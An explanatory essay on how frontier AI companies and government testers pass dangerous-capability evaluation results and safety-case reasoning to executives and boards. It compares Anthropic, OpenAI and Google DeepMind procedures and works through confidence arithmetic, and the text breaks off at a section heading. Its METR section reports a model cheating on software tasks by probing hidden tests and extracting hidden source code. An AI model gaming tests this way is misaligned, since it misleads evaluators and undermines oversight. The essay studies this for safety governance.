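# How expert evaluation results reach decision makers, and what is lost without the reasoning

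## Who passes evaluation results to whom

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release and, increasingly, during training. These abilities include breaking into computer networks and helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Specialists design and run the tests, and other people, mostly executives, then decide whether to train the model further, release it, restrict it or withhold it. These decision makers seldom have time to redo the analysis and may lack the background for it, so they rely on what the specialists give them, which may be a full argument or just a few scores and a verdict.

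*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that itself tests frontier models, compares the leading companies' written policies and finds much the same parts in each: tests meant to draw out everything a model can do, rules on when to run them, conditions for halting development or deployment, and some intention to bring in boards or outside parties as a check. How results get from the tests to the person who decides varies more, and the published documents don't fully describe it.

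### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a test, or a structured expert judgement, of what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision. The *decision maker* is the person or body that approves, restricts or refuses training or deployment. A *handoff document* is any document that carries the findings to the decision maker, such as a capability report, risk report, briefing or safety case.

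The last of these, the *safety case*, has a history in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The context matters because a model that is safe enough behind a monitored service may not be safe enough as a file that anyone can download and modify.

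The parts of a safety case are easiest to see in an example without AI. Suppose a removal firm wants to drive a van over a farmer's wooden bridge. The farmer has set a threshold of three tonnes, and anything heavier must unload first or take the long way round. The driver has the van weighed at a public weighbridge, which is the evaluation, and gets a ticket for 2.6 tonnes, which is the *evidence*. He concludes that the van is under the limit. This *claim* supports a larger claim, that the van can cross safely.

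The ticket supports the claim because the van carried the same load on the weighbridge as it will carry over the bridge. A stated reason why evidence supports a claim, or why several claims support a bigger one, is a *warrant*. Suppose someone put a piano in the van after the weighing. The ticket would still be genuine and its number correct, but the warrant would no longer hold, so the driver could not rely on the claim. "A piano went in afterwards" is a *defeater*, a specific doubt that, if true, undermines a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant.

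The driver does not have to resolve every doubt. The weighbridge may be off by 50 kilos, but he can accept this openly because he has 400 kilos to spare. A doubt that someone knowingly accepts, with reasons, is a *residual doubt*. If the driver writes all this down for the farmer, he has made a small safety case. If he only texts "2.6 tonnes, fine to cross", the farmer has the evidence and the conclusion, but nothing that would prompt him to ask about a piano.

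AI tests have the same weakness. A model's score depends on *capability elicitation*, the testers' effort to get its best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Decision makers can learn little from a low score unless they also know how hard the testers tried.

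### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, passes on evaluation results mainly through its Risk Report. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets the rules for the report. A Risk Report covers every model the company has publicly deployed, plus any internal models that pose markedly greater risks than earlier ones in two areas: high-stakes misalignment (a model pursuing harmful aims of its own in a sensitive setting) and automated research. It must include reasoning as well as results. For each threat model (a specific way an AI system might cause catastrophe), the report analyses the risk that remains after safeguards. It also explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

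The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a report. The company then collects comments from other staff, who look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about training and deployment. After approving the report, they send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of the directors.

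A finished report tends to present one view, so a director who wants to know where the specialists disagreed would look first at the comments in that package. But the policy also lets the authors use comments to improve the report, and it sets no form for what goes to the board. A reviewer's doubt might reach the board in full, with the authors' answer, or only as a reworded sentence that no director could recognise as the result of a dispute.

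Ordinarily, the board and the Trust learn of a decision but do not make it. The one exception is that both must approve the report when a *marginal risk analysis* plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's own models add comparatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. A board that received only the verdict, without the reasoning, could not tell whether this argument had played a major role, and so whether the rule applied.

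Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months, on a schedule not tied to model releases. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do. Each Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to deploy such models internally since the previous report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. A Risk Report can therefore inform later decisions as well as explain earlier ones. For decisions made between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer bases approval on the company's "risk assessments", and the policy does not require the officer to consult any particular document.

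Within the company, at least 200 employees receive the final version of the reports without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The Trust gets regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), these briefings became a formal requirement in April 2026, when the Trust also gained the power to ask for an outside review.

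### OpenAI

At OpenAI, results pass through one more step. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For example, a model reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

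Results first come from automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the actual threshold. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". Warrants and defeaters belong among these observations, but how many the report includes depends on its writers.

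The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. It may skip the deep dive if the automated test scores stay below their indicative thresholds. Under the framework, the determination depends on a holistic judgement of all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were, and not on the scores alone.

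If a model crosses a threshold, the group also receives the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. Based on both reports, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different conditions.

The group's recommendation then goes, with a rationale, to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. It also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's *An update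 on our safety & security practices* announced that this committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter.

Anthropic's chief executive receives the experts' report itself, whereas OpenAI's receives a recommendation that a committee has drawn from two reports. OpenAI's framework requires the committee to give its rationale, which is a real protection, but leaves open whether the chief executive also receives the reports. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Anthropic's policy requires the approval of the board and the Trust when the company relies on an argument about other developers.

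The framework also does not name the team that writes the two reports. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it developed in 2026, shows how an evaluation result leads to a threshold decision. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had not yet classified the model, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. After more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that it believed the model met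 the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The claims "we cannot rule it out" and "we believe it meets the threshold" need different evidence, but a one-line summary for an executive could easily label both "Critical".

Astra also reached the Critical level before OpenAI had updated its rules. The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for that level and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified some. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, but the September announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

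Two additions have come from outside that framework. One is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI documents a justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. In the terms above, this is a written warrant with a list of possible defeaters, which goes beyond what the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires.

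OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for the practice. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

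According to that later post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews the relevant reports for every deployment in scope. The two are compatible because the staged reviews cover more than deployments, but it is unclear from the post which decisions now reach the group.

### Google DeepMind

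Under Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result that serves as an early warning. These bodies are ones such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the policy's sentence on this process.

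Because the wording joins the three councils with "such as" and "and/or", an outsider cannot tell which one decides in a given case, or whether one could approve a plan that another had doubts about. The councils are asked to approve a plan for what to do, and they could approve a sensible plan without examining whether the test that set off the alert measured the right thing. The sentence does not specify whether they also receive the test results and the reasons behind them. Google may have changed the arrangement since 2025.

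### Government testers

A government body that tests a model can report to both the company and its own ministers. The company has to decide on a release and the ministry has to make policy, so they may need different explanations of the same finding.

In the United States, companies submit models for government testing voluntarily, and the process is mostly hidden. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the White House finished a framework for the tests by the beginning of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the framework or indicated when it might, so outsiders did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies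 have to release the results or disclose that a review took place. The public relies on the participants for information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework.

When a company receives a government's finding, it goes through the company's internal reporting chain. OpenAI's framework counts independent third-party assessments among its deep dives, so the Safety Advisory Group would receive them as part of a larger body of evidence. Anthropic's Risk Reports include evaluations by external parties "as appropriate". Company staff probably choose how much of the outside testers' reasoning to pass on, unless the testers brief the executives directly.

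Secrecy may prevent some testers from sharing their reasoning at all. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because so much of the necessary information is secret. Testers with security clearance might be able to warn a company about a model but not explain the warning.

Companies also share information with governments without any government test. For the more advanced of its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways an attacker might proceed, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers.

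### Internal reports and system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. The card's contents overlap with those of the document that executives use to decide on the release, but the two documents have different readers and leave out different things.

Anthropic acknowledges that its Risk Reports share much of their content with its system cards. The company adds structure and process to the reports to present an overall judgement of risk. It publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report, with cuts made, for instance, to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details from misuse. It discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

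Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report are internal documents. For major deployments, the company commits to publishing information about them: the scope of testing, the evaluations in each category, its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive context. It may redact or summarise this information. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI also promises to document the group's reasoning, but employees are entitled only to the summary.

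Several documents appear in the public record only by name, and outsiders seem never to have read them. OpenAI's are the two reports and the advisory group's written reasoning. Anthropic's are the internal comments that go to the board and the Trust, and the full Risk Reports, which only selected outside reviewers may see. In an earlier example, from February 2026, Anthropic published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The phrase implies that staff had another version.

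In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy and disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In some cases the testers had not given the model several attempts and counted the best one, or had not prompted it to reason step by step, so the tests may not have measured the model's full capabilities. An internal Capability Report disclosed these limitations, so its readers could weigh them alongside the scores. The public learned of them from a list of lapses in a policy update, which stated Anthropic's belief that the risk of having substantially underestimated the models was low but did not include the argument for that belief.

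The table sets the four routes side by side. Its row for Google DeepMind rests on the one sentence quoted above.

| Route | Produces | Reviews | Decides | Is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Internal subject-matter experts | Other staff; usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major argument | Board and Trust; at least 200 staff in full; other regular-clearance staff with minimal cuts; the public with cuts |
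| OpenAI: Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | No team named | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if it asks | Chief executive or designee; board may reverse | Board's Safety and Security Committee; staff by summary, on request; the public by redacted or summarised disclosure |
| Google DeepMind: response plan | Not stated | One or more governance councils | The same councils approve the plan | Not stated |
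| US voluntary testing | Federal government | Not public | The company, on release | Not public |

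## What a handoff contains, and what cannot be done without the reasons

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that length means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model can keep running. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

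METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

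METR usually marks these attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

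An executive who received only "11.3 hours" would probably not be alarmed, because that is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A figure of "more than 270 hours", from the same test runs, might delay a release. The right way to score cheating depends on what the executive wants to know. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task as set, so it is fair to mark a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, and then a failing score would understate its ability.

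METR did not consider any of the three time horizons robust and relied mainly on other evidence. Scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Someone who received the three time horizons without this explanation could not know that the conclusion hardly depended on them.

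The difficulty goes beyond one model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Structure, inputs, weights and reasons

A handoff document can contain four kinds of content, and METR's result has all four. The *structure* is the way a conclusion breaks down into claims, or the rule that combines results into a verdict. METR's is the statistical rule that turns successes and failures on tasks of different lengths into one time horizon. The *inputs* are the scores, probabilities, counts or ratings that go into the structure. METR's are a pass or fail for each attempt. In other handoffs they may be opinions, such as those Anthropic collected from its staff about Claude Opus 4.6.

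A *weight* is how much an input counts towards the conclusion. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it gave them a weight of zero. The *reasons* are the warrants, the defeaters raised, and the answers to those defeaters. METR's reasons include its definition of cheating and its explanation for trusting none of the three figures.

An evaluation's structure, inputs and weights fit in a spreadsheet. A reader who has them can recompute the verdict exactly and still not know whether to believe it. With METR's data, the reader could change every cheating attempt from a fail to a pass and see the time horizon jump, but the spreadsheet wouldn't show which setting was right. The reasons have to be written out in sentences, so they are easy to cut when someone shortens a document.

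A weight usually reflects a reason, but the reader can't infer the reason from the weight. Suppose a test counts for only a fifth as much as the others. The experts may have found its results erratic, thought it repeated another test, or worried that the model had seen the questions in training. Running the test more times would address the first problem but not the other two.

### A safety case in numbers

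Some methods put numbers on the warrants as well. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim they examined is that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the company will detect it and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

- The company's monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
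- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The model goes offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

Each smaller claim has evidence and a warrant (Barrett and colleagues call the warrant a side-claim). For example, the evidence for the shutdown claim might be a successful drill, and the warrant would be that the drill represents what the company would do in a real emergency. A fourth warrant covers the step from the three claims to the larger one. All the probabilities are hypothetical.

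| Part of the argument | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence in the warrant | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Step from the three claims to the larger one | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The *product method* multiplies the four numbers: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17. So the experts would have 17% confidence in the seven-day claim.

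If the experts send the decision maker only their confidence in each claim (0.6, 0.9 and 0.8), the product is 0.43. Leaving out a warrant has the same effect as treating it as certain, because both amount to multiplying by 1. The decision maker's 43% is two and a half times the experts' 17%, even though every number in the handoff is correct. Neither figure would justify relying on the seven-day claim.

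The *sum-of-doubts method* instead adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The three claims have doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7 and leave a confidence of 0.30. The four warrants add another 0.8, bringing the total doubt to 1.5. Since confidence can't be negative, the method gives 0. This is a lower bound, so the claim may still be true, but the numbers don't guarantee any confidence in it.

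The sum of doubts holds even if the claims are not independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. The chance that at least one of several claims fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing, whether or not they tend to fail together. The product method does need the claims to be independent, unless each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true.

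Both methods make high confidence very hard to reach. This small argument has seven components (three claims and four warrants). For the experts to have 95% confidence in the whole argument, their doubts about the components can total at most 5%. That is about 0.7% per component if the doubt is split equally, so each one needs about 99.3% confidence. The product method gives almost the same answer, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims, and a full safety case has many more claims.

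A decision maker who saw only the three claims would set the threshold for each one too low. Under the product method, three components at 98.3% each are enough for 95% overall. If the four unseen warrants were also at 98.3%, the actual overall figure would be 89%.

### Why the claims belong together

The two methods come from Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and checking safety cases. Under both, every extra claim with any uncertainty lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. The framework's developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are too low and depend little on the argument's structure (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025).

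Bloomfield and Rushby went back to the seven-day example and found that multiplication was right there. Each stage depends on the one before, since staff can't revise a safety case for an attack that nobody has detected. The probabilities are already conditional on the earlier stages, so their product is exact. It comes to 21.8% for the three stages, and the fourth warrant lowers this to the 17% above.

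Other arguments need different rules for combining confidence in their claims. Bloomfield and Rushby take three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and show how much the conclusion's confidence depends on why the claims support it.

| How the three claims relate | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
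| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| The strongest claim already covers everything the others cover | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each addresses the whole problem in a different way, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

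If a handoff lists the three confidences but not how the claims relate, the result could be either 0.55 or 0.997. At 0.55 the experts are barely more confident than not, while 0.997 would satisfy many decision makers.

### Results that share an assumption

The same problem arises when several tests seem to confirm one another. Suppose a model scores low on three tests of a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always scores low, but a model with it also scores low one time in three, when the testers' prompts fail to bring the ability out. Each low score is therefore three times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it.

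The decision maker starts with even odds. If the prompts succeed or fail independently on each test, the three results multiply to give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 that the model lacks the ability, a probability of 96%.

But perhaps the testers used the same prompting method on all three tests, and it works on this model either every time or never. If it failed on the first test, it also failed on the second and third, so those two low scores add no evidence. The odds that the model lacks the dangerous ability stay at 3 to 1, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it has the ability, instead of slightly under 4%.

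Both sets of testers would report three low scores, each favouring the same conclusion by 3 to 1. Starting from even odds, the conclusion is 96% likely if the three results are independent, and 75% likely if the second and third add nothing to the first. To choose between these figures, the decision maker needs to know whether the results count as separate evidence, and why. The right figure will often be between the two, because tests can share some assumptions and not others.

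Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar warning about two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence in the same conclusion. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 74%, but depending on how much they overlap, it could be anything from 49% to 98%.

Dependence can also come from the organisation. Barrett and colleagues note that detecting attacks, revising the safety case and taking the model offline may all rely on the same budget, people and research. A staffing cut could weaken all three at once, and a reader given only a list of confidences would not see that risk.

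### What the receiver can no longer do

People usually read a handoff document once and then rely on it for some time. When new information arrives, they have to work out which part of the old result it affects.

To take a small example, METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and by how much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark index showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, whereas the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. METR says its figure was higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models. Without that explanation, a reader might think that progress had sped up again since the system card, or that METR disagreed with Anthropic's method.

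Even a comparison between two time horizons needs some explanation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. So it is much easier for a model's time horizon to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian suggests reading time horizons alongside plots that show whether they measure what they should.

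A result can also stop being valid when someone applies it elsewhere. If the company in the cyberattack example released its model as a downloadable file, it could no longer take the model offline, so neither the shutdown claim nor the seven-day claim would hold. A decision maker who had the argument would see this at once, but one who had only a note that the company could contain a new attack within a week might apply that assurance to the new release.

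Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters overestimate what AI can do when they extend METR's time horizons to real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the length of task that AI could handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He also points out that benchmark tasks need answers that a machine can mark, while real work is messier. His argument is about whether the result applies to other work, and it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. Readers can judge whether the result applies only if they know how testers chose and marked the tasks.

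Reasons also give a critic something to challenge. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the speed of a whole company. A board member could make the second point without technical training, but only after learning that the figure came from employees judging their own work.

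Finally, a decision maker may want to know which safeguard to improve. Barrett and colleagues consider two doubts about the seven-day claim. The first is that earlier novel attacks, which did not involve AI, went unnoticed for many weeks. If further work refuted this doubt, confidence in detection would rise from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the whole claim from 0.17 to 0.25. The second doubt is that staff have ignored the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the system running. Refuting it would raise confidence in the shutdown claim from 0.8 to 0.9, but confidence in the whole claim to only 0.20. On these numbers, the company should look into its monitoring first.

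But the ranking depends on whether the second doubt is applied to the claim or to the warrant. Barrett and colleagues describe it as a doubt about a warrant, because a successful drill proves little if staff would behave differently under pressure. Their calculation nevertheless raises confidence in the claim and leaves the warrant at 0.7. If refuting the doubt made the warrant certain instead, the total would reach 0.25, the same as for better monitoring. A decision maker who received only the two totals, 0.25 and 0.20, would have no reason to question the ranking.

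### NASA's study of confidence calculations

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. If one were reliable, decision makers would have less need to read the argument. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 of these methods, from 15 papers, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They reproduced each paper's example where they could, then changed the details to see whether the results still made sense.

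For nine of the techniques, they found a case with an implausible result. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was hard to vary.

With six techniques, plenty of good evidence could hide a serious gap. In a test of one of them, Graydon and Holloway took an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards and replaced the good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence. The technique's measure of support for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still counted as acceptable.

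They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The support fell to 0.08, although the system and its behaviour had not changed. Three of the 12 techniques were sensitive in this way to how someone chose to count the hazards.

Another technique took into account whether the engineers had found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A reader who saw only the final figure would barely notice that the experts had almost no confidence in the list's completeness.

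A fourth example was a questionnaire about the people who compile and check a list of hazards. It asked whether they worked independently, whether they had attended the relevant workshops, and whether there was information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who met every condition, including the last, because a long record of failure would count as information on their competence. The technique could then give their list a very high rating.

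These cases show that the techniques can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. The evidence in their favour was also thin, and none of the evidence for or against them concerned frontier AI. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and their judgements differed from one technique's results by about as much as from their own when they repeated the exercise. But the researchers had also used this experiment to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but this shows only what they expected.

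Graydon and Holloway also found that few of the papers explained how to use the result in a decision. A confidence of 80% might be far too low to put a system into service, just enough, or more than enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the failures arise because people apply the calculations to unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check the logic and look for defeaters, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. They would reject a list of hazards that almost certainly had gaps before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method also multiplies by confidence in the warrant, so a doubtful list lowers the result in proportion.

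This answers many of the NASA examples, although the new method is supported by derivations and worked examples, not by trials with practitioners. The number also depends on someone first reading the reasons, and a decision maker who receives only the number has to trust that this was done well. In *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the same approach, assessors use the number to keep track of the strong and weak parts of an argument, not to make the overall decision.

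### When numbers alone are enough

Numbers have an advantage over vague words. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision makers read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure. But numbers can also lead people to overlook a good reason. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers worried about how the rubber seals in its boosters would hold up in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

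The case for sending numbers without reasons is narrower. One argument is speed. If an automated monitor detects that a model is attacking a network, the person who can shut it down shouldn't have to read a safety case first. A bare number works well here because people have agreed beforehand what it means and what to do when it crosses a threshold. Bare numbers are also easier to justify when a false alarm does little harm. If a high test score triggers a closer look at a model, a misleading score wastes only some time and money. It is riskier to let a company skip the closer look because of a low score, since nobody may notice the mistake.

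Secrecy is harder to argue with, because a full explanation can sometimes do harm. METR's study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's tentative finding that no major obstacle was in sight for the next year.

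The public still has some grounds for relying on METR, which saw the evidence and is separate from the company. *Warranted deference* means relying on someone else's understanding while stating why that reliance is justified. How far to defer depends on the tester's arrangement with the company. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusion as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It warned readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight. Even when the evidence is withheld, a handoff can include details like these so that readers know how much trust the result requires.

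A good track record can also stand in for an explanation. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If 19 out of 20 of a forecaster's predictions of sun come true, people can rely on the next one without studying meteorology. They can likewise rely on a group whose combined estimates have been well calibrated, meaning that things the group calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

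This works when there are many similar predictions and someone checks how they turned out. Catastrophes from AI models are too rare to provide such a record, and a forecaster who did well on last year's models may do worse on a model that cheats in new ways. Graydon and Holloway saw a similar obstacle in other industries, where accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Calibration may be more useful for smaller questions that come up often, such as whether a model will pass a certain test within six months.

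The last argument is that the reasons in a document may not be the real ones. People often reach a conclusion first and justify it afterwards, and a well-written justification can make a weak result more convincing than the score alone would. Barrett and colleagues expect developers who write a safety case to argue towards the conclusion that their system is safe. Decision makers therefore have good reason to be suspicious of an explanation that appears only after the experts have settled on an answer, particularly if nobody has tried to refute it.

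Removing the explanation does not remove the bias, because if the experts wanted the model to pass, that wish may already have influenced which tests they ran and how they scored them. Barrett and colleagues propose having other people, inside and outside the company, search the argument for flaws. Those people need to see the reasons, even if the reasons came late. For example, if a company cites a drill as proof that it can shut a model down in a day, a critic can ask who knew about the drill in advance, which a critic who saw only a confidence of 0.8 would not know to ask.

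## How a survey of sixteen staff became a finding of very low risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research to be very low. The worry is that AI could speed up work in fields such as robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself so much that the balance of power between nations shifts, or that AI systems with dangerous goals gain control of powerful new technology.

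The rating rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR later reviewed this part of the report and saw the survey's questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the model's system card let outsiders trace the finding from the wording of the question to the verdict.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

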